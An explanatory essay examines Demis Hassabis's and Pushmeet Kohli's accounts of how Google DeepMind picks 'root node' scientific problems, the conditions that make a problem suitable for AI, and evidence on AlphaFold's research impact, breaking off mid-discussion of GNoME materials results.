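# Demis Hassabis's "root node problems": how Google DeepMind says it chooses scientific problems

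## What Hassabis and Kohli mean by a root node problem

A root node problem is a scientific problem whose solution would open whole new branches of research. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has used the phrase in public since at least 2019 to explain which scientific problems the lab wants to take on. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs the lab's science unit, uses it too. The standard example is protein structure prediction, or working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, the lab's program for predicting protein structures.

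Google DeepMind looks for problems that are important and that also suit current AI methods. A suitable problem has a vast number of candidate solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulator. A problem can meet either requirement without meeting the other, and the root node idea concerns only importance.

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message about changes at the lab by Google's chief executive and Hassabis (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis became the lab's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). The statements that define the root node idea date from 2019 to early 2026, when Hassabis was still the lab's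 chief executive. Kohli came to the lab from Microsoft Research. According to his staff profile, Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*, he is now chief scientist of Google Cloud and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, and still leads the science unit he founded. The unit builds AI systems for biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

### The tree and the bottleneck

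In computer science, a tree arranges items so that every item except one has exactly one parent. The exception is the root node. All the other items descend from it, so the path down to any of them starts there. Hassabis probably encountered this structure early. In *Demis Hassabis*, a 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he recalled writing a program to play the board game Othello when he was about twelve, using the search methods of the chess programs of the time. Such a program treats the current position as the root and the possible moves as branches.

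His clearest definition is in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*. Hassabis described a "tree of all knowledge" in which solving certain problems, the root nodes, will "unlock entire new branches of research". He was certain that protein folding was one of them, and he also included fusion energy, weather systems, materials design and fundamental mathematics. A tree has only one root, so he presumably means nodes near the root, with many branches beyond them.

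James Manyika, who asked the questions, is a senior Google executive, and much of the other evidence about the phrase also comes from the lab. These sources are better evidence of how the lab describes its choices than of how it made them.

Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024), including Kohli, put the idea a little more cautiously in an earlier essay from the lab, *A new golden age of discovery*. They write that the science team starts by asking whether a problem is significant enough to justify a large investment of time and resources, and they credit Hassabis with the tree as a "mental model" for answering that question. Their examples are protein structure prediction and quantum chemistry, which deals with how electrons behave in molecules and materials. They write that solving such problems "could" open new branches of research "and applications". Hassabis's 2026 definition leaves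 out the "could" and doesn't mention applications.

In his *Daedalus* essay, *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) keeps the phrase "root node problem" but describes the problems he looks for as "foundational scientific bottlenecks" whose removal would set off cascades of further discovery. He then asks which of them are out of reach, meaning that scientists broadly agree traditional methods will not solve them within a decade.

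Neither Hassabis nor Kohli mentions the difference between a root and a bottleneck, but it matters for anyone trying to apply the idea. One can count the existing research projects that a bottleneck is holding up, but the research that would follow from solving a root problem does not exist yet, so any claim about it is a forecast.

### The phrase since 2019

The earliest confirmed public use of the phrase is in an episode of the lab's own podcast, which DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) dates to 17 September 2019. In the transcript, titled *Demis Hassabis* and published by DeepMind, Hassabis told the mathematician Hannah Fry that he had a working list of "a dozen to a couple of dozen" scientific problems that he felt were "these kinds of root node problems". The wording suggests he had already been using the phrase for some time. When Fry asked for the list, he laughed and said he couldn't,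 but he named cheap, abundant, clean energy as one item.

He reasoned that cheap energy would solve the shortage of fresh water in many poor communities "almost straight away", because desalination technology already exists but uses too much energy for poor countries to afford. Solving every problem on the list, he thought, would transform society for the better and open up areas of medicine and science.

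In 2022 Hassabis told Fridman about the "tree of all knowledge", but he used the image differently. The tree stood for everything there is to know, most of which humanity has yet to learn, and he wanted AI to help explore as much of it as possible. He said little about which problems come before others. In the same interview he used "bottleneck problems" for something smaller than a root node. When the lab enters a field such as fusion, he said, it asks an expert what is still stopping fusion from working, then looks for obstacles that AI methods could address. The lab chose the control of plasma, the extremely hot matter inside a reactor. So "fusion" may be the root node while the project tackles one obstacle among several, and whether a root node problem has been solved depends on whether the term refers to the field or the obstacle.

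The 2024 essay and the two *Daedalus* pieces followed. The order of events makes it unclear whether the idea guided DeepMind's choice of protein folding. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, DeepMind began developing AlphaFold in 2018, a year before the first confirmed use of the phrase. Griffin and colleagues trace part of the inspiration to Hassabis's student days and a friend who was obsessed with protein folding. Hassabis may already have been sorting problems by what they would unlock, or he may have cared about this one for years before it became the best illustration of a rule, and the public record is consistent with either explanation.

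### Kohli's four conditions

Kohli gave a more procedural account in an interview of 1 May 2026, Lubroth (2026), *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence*. He called it a "very simple algorithm", and the unit takes on a problem only if it meets all four conditions:

1. The research community agrees completely that a solution would be transformative, in that it would change the whole way something is done.
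2. The community also agrees that a solution is inevitable. Kohli's reason is that the unit does not want to work on infeasible things.
3. There is "almost a consensus" that the solution will not come in the next five to ten years.
4. The unit believes the community is right about the importance and the inevitability and wrong about the date. It expects to need half or a third of the time.

If specialists expect a solution in ten years, the unit would expect to reach it in three to five, which is five to seven years sooner. Kohli does not say so, but his conditions imply that those years are the unit's whole contribution. If the solution really was inevitable, the new branches would have opened anyway. This is a more modest claim than "unlocking" suggests, though having something transformative seven years earlier could still be worth a great deal.

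Kohli said the unit has taken on roughly two new problems a year over eight or nine years, which makes sixteen to eighteen in all. This figure counts the problems the unit started and doesn't show how many it solved. He said the pace is slow because the team must first understand why a problem is interesting and which measurements would show progress. The total is consistent with the size of the list Hassabis described in 2019, but that may be chance.

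The four conditions do not obviously apply to some of the unit's best-known work. Kohli told Lubroth that systems such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for new algorithms, and AI Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, are meant to speed up science in general. They were not built to solve one particular problem.

### Where the two accounts come apart

Hassabis defines a root node problem by what its solution would lead to, while Kohli's conditions are about what experts believe. The two sets of criteria will usually pick out the same problems, but it is easy to find cases where they differ. The two cases below start from Hassabis's own examples, though neither he nor Kohli offers them as tests of the concept.

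The problem of gravity in 1910 clearly fits Hassabis's definition of a root node, but it would not have met Kohli's conditions. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis proposed testing for true machine creativity by training a system only on material from 1910 or earlier and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Einstein's theory opened modern cosmology and the study of black holes. But few physicists in 1910 were asking for a replacement for Newton's theory of gravity, and there was no complete agreement that one would be transformative, let alone inevitable.

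In 2019 Hassabis imagined a battery that was 50 percent more efficient than existing ones, cost a tenth as much and lasted ten times as long. Specialists would surely agree that such a battery would be transformative. If they also thought it was inevitable but ten years away, and the unit thought it could develop it in four, the project would meet all of Kohli's conditions. But suppose the battery worked for reasons chemists already understand, so that it changed transport and power grids without opening a new branch of research. Developing it would not be a root node problem under the 2026 definition, though it would be an excellent one judging by how Hassabis talked in 2019, when the payoff included clean water and a better society. "Unlock" has been used for both kinds of payoff, so whether a project qualifies can depend on which kind is meant.

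A charitable reading reconciles the two accounts by treating expert agreement as evidence that a problem is a root node, rather than as part of what makes it one. On this reading, the unit asks the people who would use a solution because nobody can observe in advance what it will lead to. Kohli does not say this, but it fits the order of his essay, which defines the target first and then brings in the scientists' opinions.

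### Can anyone know beforehand?

People at the lab have said that much of what follows from a discovery is unforeseeable, which seems hard to reconcile with choosing problems by what their solutions will make possible. Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the lab gave AlphaFold away partly because it had so many downstream applications "that we couldn't possibly even imagine what they all were". Griffin and colleagues write that new advances have always opened "unpredictable regions" on the map of knowledge.

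Some of the demand is visible early, so this is less awkward than it looks. Griffin and colleagues report that determining one protein structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. Biologists clearly wanted far more structures than they could get at that price, so it was safe to predict that many of them would use a fast and accurate substitute. The further prediction that whole new fields would grow out of it was a guess that depended on the first.

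Desalination is an even clearer case of visible demand, because the plants already exist and the obstacle is the cost of energy. But it is far from a new branch of research, since nobody has to discover anything new for the plants to produce water. This seems to be a general difficulty with the importance test. The consequences people can foresee most confidently tend to be more of something they already want, while a root node problem is defined as one that opens new branches of research.

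### The objection to consensus

"Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," Hassabis told Manyika. A lab that waits for complete agreement on a problem's importance starts work after somebody else has done that part, so it will favour old and famous problems. Protein structure prediction, for example, had been a grand challenge for fifty years when AlphaFold 2 appeared.

Kohli seems comfortable with this division of labour. He told Lubroth that human scientists will continue to decide what the problem is for the foreseeable future, while AI takes over more and more of the solving. His conditions suit a unit that sees its job as speeding up work on questions the field has already asked.

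There are decent reasons for the rule. A company with a powerful method has a strong incentive to decide that the problems its method can solve are the important ones, and asking outsiders is some protection against that. A unit that starts two projects a year also doesn't need to find every worthwhile problem in science, and the recognised problems may well supply enough good ones. The exclusion would do more harm if universities and public funders adopted the same rule, because then hardly anyone would pay for work on questions that only a few people find interesting.

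The bigger difficulty is applying the definition, because Kohli does not tell Lubroth whose agreement counts or how the unit finds out whether experts agree. "Complete consensus" is a very demanding standard in any field, and in his essay he writes only that scientists "broadly agree" about timing. The unit also trusts experts on a problem's importance and inevitability, but not on dates. That can be reasonable, because specialists estimate how long a problem will take using the methods they know, and a machine learning group may know a better one but has no such advantage in judging what biology needs. But a claim to have solved a problem in a third of the expected time depends on what experts expected at the start. Unless somebody recorded those forecasts, nobody can check the claim afterwards, and experts who have just seen a problem solved may misremember how hard they thought it was.

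### Whether knowledge is a tree

Hassabis's energy example is not a tree, because in a tree each item has only one parent. He said cheap energy could come from fusion, from much better solar panels combined with much better batteries, or from room-temperature superconductors. He also acknowledged that desalination technology might need improving. In that case, clean water depends on both cheap energy and better desalination, and there are several ways to get the cheap energy.

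The tree metaphor also fits poorly with his view of where discoveries come from. He told Manyika that the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years will come from combining distant fields, but the branches of a tree never rejoin. AlphaFold, for example, combined machine learning with some 150,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades.

A network would be a better picture, with an arrow from each result to every result that uses it, and as many arrows coming in as needed. Hassabis was only offering an image in conversation, but the difference affects how one judges a problem's importance. In a tree the root has no substitute, so a problem's importance is roughly the amount that hangs below it. In a network, importance also depends on whether there is a way round the problem and what else must be in place before a solution is useful. If solar panels and batteries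 become cheap enough first, fusion will have a much weaker claim to be what unlocks clean water, although the physics will be as hard and interesting as before. And if desalination plants remain too expensive to build, some communities will still lack water even with cheap energy from either source.

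## What makes a problem suitable for AI

The suitability test asks whether current AI methods could solve a problem. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture of 8 December, listed three conditions:

1. The problem has a massive combinatorial search space. The search space is the set of all candidate solutions, and it is combinatorial when each candidate combines many smaller choices.
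2. There is a clear objective function, a number that says how good a candidate is and that the system tries to raise or lower.
3. There is plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. A simulator is a program that imitates a real system well enough to generate training data or test candidates.

The conversation in Hassabis and Manyika lists the same three features and adds that a project should ideally have both data and a simulator. In a lecture at Cambridge, *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2025) said that the lab also looks for these three features in industrial problems.

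### How the conditions work together

The conditions follow from how the method works. The system first learns a model of the search space from data or simulation. It then uses the model to decide where to look and the objective function to rank what it finds.

A huge search space makes a problem hard, but it is also the reason to use a learned model. If there were only ten thousand candidates, a computer could check them all. Griffin and colleagues point out that a protein with 400 amino acids has 20^400 possible sequences, or about 10^520. At that scale, the system can examine only a tiny fraction of the candidates, and without data or a simulator it cannot learn which ones are promising. Without an objective, it could keep generating plausible candidates but would have no basis for choosing among them.

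Besides meeting the three conditions, a problem needs a search space with some structure to learn. Guessing the secret key of a well-designed cipher meets all three, since the number of keys is vast, it is obvious when a key works, and anyone can produce unlimited training examples by encrypting text. Learning still fails, because the designers made sure that a nearly correct key gives output as useless as any other wrong key. Hassabis expects most natural systems to have learnable structure, since they have stable forms that evolved and survived over time. In his Nobel lecture, he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. AlphaFold is some support for that, but nobody has shown that it holds generally.

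### From Go to proteins

The board game Go meets the conditions almost perfectly. It has about 10^170 possible positions, the objective is to win, and the rules allow exact simulation. In the Cambridge lecture, Hassabis described how the lab's Go programs learned by self-play. The first version plays perhaps 100,000 games against itself, more or less at random. Those games are used to train a second version to predict which moves are likely and who will win. If the new version wins at least 55 percent of a 100-game match against the old one, it replaces it and generates better games for the next round. After 17 or 18 rounds, in a day or less, the program is stronger than a world champion. During a game, the program's neural network picks out the few lines of play worth examining.

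Proteins have an even larger search space and no explicit rules. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, by an estimate dating back to the researcher Cyrus Levinthal in the 1960s. A computer checking a billion billion shapes every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. Yet real proteins fold in milliseconds, which Hassabis took as a sign that something in the physics guides them and that a model might learn it.

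Simulating the physics had not worked well enough. Kohli told Lubroth that people had tried to build supercomputers to follow the motion of a protein's atoms over milliseconds, and that even those fell short. So the project depended on data. Hassabis has put the number of known structures at 150,000 and at about 170,000, and he told Manyika that it was "just about enough". The quality of the data also mattered, and Griffin and colleagues credit the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, whose professional curators set standards. Journals also required researchers to deposit a structure there before publishing it.

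### Scoring a predicted protein

CASP, the protein prediction contest held every two years since 1994, provided a way to measure progress. The organisers collect around 100 proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and the organisers compare them with the real structures.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the real one and counts how many residues, the amino acids in the chain, are close to their true positions. There are four cut-offs: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. If P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström, and so on, then

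GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a protein has 200 residues, and a prediction places 120 of them within 1 ångström of their correct positions, 150 within 2, 180 within 4 and 190 within 8. The percentages are 60, 75, 90 and 95, so the score is their average, 80.

The wider cut-offs give partial credit. If every residue were 1.5 ångströms out, the prediction would fail the strictest cut-off and still score 75. A team can therefore see that it is improving long before its predictions are good enough to use. According to Hassabis, winning scores on the hardest proteins had stayed near 60 for a decade, while experimenters wanted accuracy to within the width of an atom, which corresponds to a score of about 90. AlphaFold 1 beat the next best system by almost 50 percent in 2018 but was still not accurate enough, and AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy in 2020.

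The biochemist Christian Anfinsen hypothesised that a protein in nature settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the one from which it has no tendency to change further. Hassabis gave Manyika free energy as his example of an objective in a natural system. AlphaFold 2, however, learned by reducing the error between its predictions and experimentally determined structures. Both objectives differ from the GDT score. Kohli names atomic-level accuracy as the goal, which is closer to what the contest measured.

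The difference affects how literally one should take the description of AI as a guided search. A Go program searches during the game, estimating how likely each line of play is to win. AlphaFold 2 cannot search for the shape with the smallest error when it receives a new protein, because it has no known structure to compare with. Instead, the network builds a structure directly and refines it, over 192 steps by Hassabis's count. The objective was used mainly in training. A project with enough correct answers to learn from can therefore manage without calculating nature's own objective, which makes the second condition easier to meet than his free-energy example suggests.

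### Supplying a missing ingredient

Griffin and colleagues write that a problem often suits AI in principle before its inputs exist, and then it "needs to be stored for later". Protein folding was itself stored for years, from Hassabis's student days in the 1990s until the start of AlphaFold. He dates that start to 2016, almost immediately after the team returned from its Go match in Seoul, and said the lab felt its techniques were finally mature enough. (Scientific American gives 2018, which is when the first version entered CASP.) CASP had already been running for 22 years by 2016, so the wait was partly for a method, which is not one of the three conditions.

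Fusion data was scarce because reactors are complex and expensive and, as Griffin and colleagues note, decades of results from publicly funded experiments remain unreleased. DeepMind's partner, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), had just developed a fast and accurate simulator of the plasma in a tokamak, a reactor that confines plasma with magnetic fields. Between 2019 and 2021 the partners used simulated trials in place of the missing data to train a system by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. The system adjusted the magnetic fields, the simulator calculated how the plasma would respond, and the score reflected how close the plasma came to the desired shape. The team also relied on a new reinforcement learning algorithm, so the same project might have failed a few years earlier.

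Mathematics lacked a usable objective and had little training data. Language models wrote convincing proofs that contained false steps, and experts could not check millions of attempts. Lean, a programming language for proofs, solves this problem because a computer can check every step of a proof written in it. But people had written relatively few proofs in Lean, so there was little to train on.

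Kohli says the team behind AlphaProof, the lab's theorem-proving system, got round the shortage by training a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate ordinary problem statements into Lean. This gave AlphaProof a large library of problems without solutions, which it tried to prove or disprove. Lean checked the attempts, and each verified proof became training material that helped with harder problems. Over several weeks, AlphaProof worked through millions of problems in preparation for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. With a companion system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal result.

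A pass-or-fail check gives no credit for a proof that is almost finished. Griffin and colleagues describe this danger when they say that a good problem should yield intermediate results, and that one that is too hard produces too little signal to learn from. During the contest, AlphaProof dealt with this by generating variations of each problem and training on the ones it could prove, until it found a full solution to the original. AlphaProof Nexus, a system for research mathematics that DeepMind presented in May 2026, uses more information from each failed attempt. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes how Lean's error messages feed directly into the next attempt.

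Some evidence from outside the lab suggests that this kind of checking is worth having. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45 percent came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs its own tests before people rely on it.

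AlphaEvolve has fewer requirements. A language model proposes whole programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system develops the better ones further. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli said that it needs only an evaluator that can quickly measure how good a proposal is. One task was to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers using as few multiplications as possible. The best known method took 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, a clear improvement by that measure. On more than fifty open problems, it matched the best known solution in 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent.

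AlphaEvolve does not need a special dataset for each problem, because its language model has already learned to write code. With a model this general, the third condition is much easier to meet and the evaluator becomes the main constraint. Kohli added that if the evaluator is an imperfect computer model of something physical, people still have to test the results in the real world.

### A proof that Lean checked at the end

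Aarhus University divides AI systems for research mathematics into formal ones, which write their proofs in Lean, and informal ones, which write ordinary mathematical prose for experts to check. DeepMind's latest major result combines the two. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the lab posted a proof of one case of the 1980s conjecture on 2 December 2026.

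The conjecture concerns imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems formed by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the ordinary fractions. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but in these fields factorisation can fail to be unique. A finite collection of elements called the class group measures how badly it fails. The mathematicians Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. DeepMind proved the case for the 5-torsion, the elements that give the identity (the group's equivalent of 1) when raised to the fifth power. The average number of such elements across all imaginary quadratic fields is 2. Mathematicians had known the corresponding result for the 3-torsion since 1971.

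The most detailed account is *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, reached the answer in stages. The best earlier result, from 2000, allowed the average to grow roughly as the fourth root of X, where X is the size limit on the fields being counted. Cogentic first reduced this to a power of the logarithm of X, which grows far more slowly. It then proved that the average stays below a fixed bound, that it is greater than 1, and finally that it equals 2. Each stage produced a theorem in its own right, the kind of intermediate result that Griffin and colleagues recommend.

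During the search, the agents wrote in ordinary mathematical language. Several worked on different approaches in parallel, while reviewer agents assumed every step was wrong and every citation fake until they had proof otherwise. Dead ends and the correct parts of failed drafts went into a permanent record. Lean verified the main theorems after the written proof was complete. The search had no single number to maximise and relied on the strict reviewers instead. If that works in other fields, the second condition may be stricter than it needs to be, although few fields have anything like Lean to check the result afterwards.

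The agents also had expert guidance from Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and DeepMind. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he took his doctorate under Lenstra. Pagano worked out the central idea from the finished proof, turned it into a method for any odd prime, and gave the method to the agents to try on other problems. Radar Digital credits the lab's Superhuman Reasoning team and does not mention Kohli's science unit, so the result is better evidence of what AI can now do than of how that unit chooses its problems.

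### The virtual cell

A virtual cell is a computer model of a living cell on which biologists could run experiments. Hassabis told Manyika that he has wanted one for over twenty years, because researchers could explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory only to confirm them. He sees AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of single proteins, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts how pairs of molecules interact, as steps towards it. The next step might be to model a pathway, which is a chain of such interactions, and then a yeast cell, which is a complete organism.

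For now the project fails both parts of the third condition. Kohli told Lubroth that a protein is roughly the same whether it is measured in Asia, Europe or Africa, but cells can behave quite differently, and that existing collections of cell data are so noisy and variable that models struggle with them. A simulator can't fill the gap either, since "we are very far from simulating a whole cell". Nobody yet knows how much data would be enough. Kohli wants biologists to work this out systematically, as AI researchers did for language models, and to consider which cell types and interventions the data cover.

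Defining the objective may be a further difficulty, though Kohli does not put it this way. Researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured structure. A virtual cell would have to predict how a cell responds to many drugs and genetic changes, and researchers would have to decide how much each response counts. Kohli sees these difficulties as a reason for more investment and time, and says he has not yet met a scientific problem he knows to be infeasible.

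### Which test comes first

Kohli starts from the bottleneck and writes that he has never thought of AI as "a solution in search of a problem". Griffin and colleagues likewise put importance before suitability. Hassabis reversed this order when talking with Manyika. He listed the three conditions for suitability, then said that "beyond that" the lab looks for problems with huge impact, and brought up root nodes at that point.

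The order of the two tests matters when the lab doesn't have time to run both on every problem. If it did, and each test gave a plain yes or no, the order would make no difference. In the invented example below, a problem needs at least 5 out of 10 on each test. The lab has time to score all four problems on whichever test it runs first, but only the top two on the second.

| Invented problem | Importance | Suitability |
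|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 10 |

A lab that tests importance first considers A and B, rejects A as unsuitable, and takes on B. If it tested suitability first, it would consider D and C, reject D as unimportant, and take on C. It would never consider B, which is more important than C and suitable enough.

The order also affects what happens to A. A lab that considers suitability first drops A before asking whether it matters, while a lab that considers importance first knows A matters and has a reason to save it for later or help build the simulator or dataset it needs.

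The order in which Hassabis lists the tests is weak evidence of how the lab makes decisions. Manyika had just asked whether natural systems lend themselves to being learned, so Hassabis had reason to start with suitability. AlphaFold's history doesn't show which test the lab applies first either, since Hassabis told his Cambridge audience that he was drawn to protein folding partly because CASP existed.

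AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system for finding faster ways to multiply matrices, fits Kohli's account less well. He told Sequoia Capital that the lab had already built agents that could search large spaces in games, and set out to use the same kind of model to discover new algorithms. The lab therefore started from the tool, but the problem was still worthwhile, because computers multiply matrices constantly and AlphaTensor improved on results that had stood for fifty years.

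## Whether solving the chosen problems opened new research

Solving a problem opened new research if scientists then did work they would not otherwise have done. Counts of users and citations can't show this, because a biologist might look up a predicted structure and then run the experiment already planned, or cite AlphaFold because everyone in the field does. Better evidence comes from comparing similar proteins, or similar researchers, that the new tool affected to different degrees.

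AlphaFold is widely used. DeepMind put the first 365,000 predicted structures online in July 2021, and a year later the database held more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaFold* that by November 2025 more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries.

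### Proteins that had no structure before

The best comparison so far is in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). They started from SwissProt, a curated database of some 570,000 biologically important proteins. About 8 percent of these proteins already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out, so a prediction added little for them and much more for the rest. If missing structures had been holding research back, work on the proteins without one should have grown faster after 2021 than work on the others.

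Hill and Stein counted the papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that determined structures. Before AlphaFold, research on proteins with solved structures and research on those without was growing at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40 percent.

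These percentages compare growth rates. If the number of papers on solved proteins grew by 10 percent, an estimate of 22 percent would mean that the number on unsolved proteins grew by about 34 percent, because 1.10 × 1.22 = 1.34. But the estimate could also be 22 percent if the total number of papers stayed the same and researchers moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones. The result is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, and weaker evidence that it increased the total amount of biological research.

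Two further checks point to AlphaFold as the cause. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones did, although only about 2 percent of all the protein papers cited them. DeepMind made no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein also compared short unsolved proteins on either side of that cutoff. Research grew faster on those just long enough to get a prediction, but the sample was small, and the plausible range for 2024 ran from 2 to 200 times.

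One of their examples is close to what Hassabis promised. The biochemist Andrea Pauli was studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for Tmem81, a protein nobody had connected with reproduction, led them to suspect that it formed a complex with two other sperm proteins and that this complex recognised Bouncer. Experiments confirmed the idea, and the group published it in 2024.

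Still, Pauli had been asking her question for years. The statistics have a similar limit, because Hill and Stein sorted papers into existing subjects such as protein function, gene expression and disease. They found growth in five of the six largest, so AlphaFold expanded research in several established fields of biology. Their method could not detect an entirely new field, and a new field might take longer than three years to appear.

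### What changed for experimenters

Researchers kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate after 2021 as before. More than 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of the study came from data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. One reason they kept experimenting is that AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while an experiment can capture the shape it takes when a drug or another protein binds to it. Predictions also contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. They add that structural biologists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

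AlphaFold did make some of these experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is much quicker if they can start from a similar structure, using a method called molecular replacement. Just under half of crystallography projects on proteins with no known relative used this method before AlphaFold, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By the end of the study, AlphaFold predictions were the starting model in more than half of the cases where researchers used the method on a protein without a close relative and named their model.

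In a second large study, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers rather than proteins. They matched scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with others who had similar records, and did the same for other leading methods in structural biology. Those who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent above the baseline, a bigger increase than for the other methods, and their structures were less like known ones. Individual researchers who built on it published 2.5 percent more papers and laboratories 5.1 percent more, about the same increase as for other new methods.

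AlphaFold's users submit many more structures while the total barely changes, which may partly be because AlphaFold attracted people who were about to submit more anyway. Hill and Stein cite work by Yu (2026) showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Matching users with non-users who have similar past records removes some of this bias, but a laboratory with a large new grant might take up AlphaFold and also run more experiments because of the grant. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot establish strict cause and effect. They also infer who used AlphaFold from citations, which probably overstates its use.

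Google DeepMind commissioned and supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, kept full control of the method and the report, according to the lab's *Impacts of AI in Science*. Hill and Stein's design is more convincing on cause and effect, because whether a protein already had a structure in 2021 did not depend on who later chose to use AlphaFold.

### No drugs in human trials yet

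Hill and Stein looked for the same shift in early drug research, where chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no significant increase in tests on previously unsolved proteins, though their estimates were imprecise and drug companies keep much of this work private. Their preferred explanation is that biologists must first find out what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease. A shortage of promising targets is an unlikely explanation, because by one estimate drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of those. Papers on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease have increased sharply, so drug research may follow.

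Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded within Alphabet in 2021 and still runs, aims to turn this line of work into medicines. As of mid-November 2026, none of its drugs had entered human trials. Hassabis said in 2024 that trials would begin by the end of 2025, and the target later moved to the end of 2026, according to Agent Scout (2026). On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology. The company said it was moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials" but did not name the first drug or give a date for the first human dose, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) points out.

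A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so a delay of a year or so is weak evidence about whether the approach works. Isomorphic's own research gives a better idea of how much AlphaFold left to do. A drug designer needs to know where a small molecule will sit on a protein and how tightly it will bind. On the hardest test cases, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule correctly about a quarter of the time. Isomorphic's newer system does so about half the time and also estimates how tightly the molecule binds. If one of the company's drugs succeeds, AlphaFold 2 will deserve some of the credit, but so will several later solutions to different problems.

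### GNoME and the 800 years

Materials design is also on Hassabis's list of root node problems. In November 2023 DeepMind published results from GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals and predicts which are stable. The company reported 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable, and said this was equivalent to 800 years of progress.

Stability is something a computer can score. It compares the energy of a proposed crystal with that of the best alternative, which is the lowest-energy mixture of other compounds containing the same elements in the same proportions:

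ΔE = E(crystal) − E(best alternative)

If ΔE is zero or less, the crystal has no lower-energy mixture to break down into, so it counts as stable in the calculation. The 2.2 million crystals met this criterion when compared with known compounds. About 380,000 still met it when they were also compared with one another.

The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the results and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. One problem is that the energies apply at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, stability depends on the free energy, roughly E − TS, where E is the energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy. Entropy is greater when the atoms can be arranged in more ways, so heat favours disorder.

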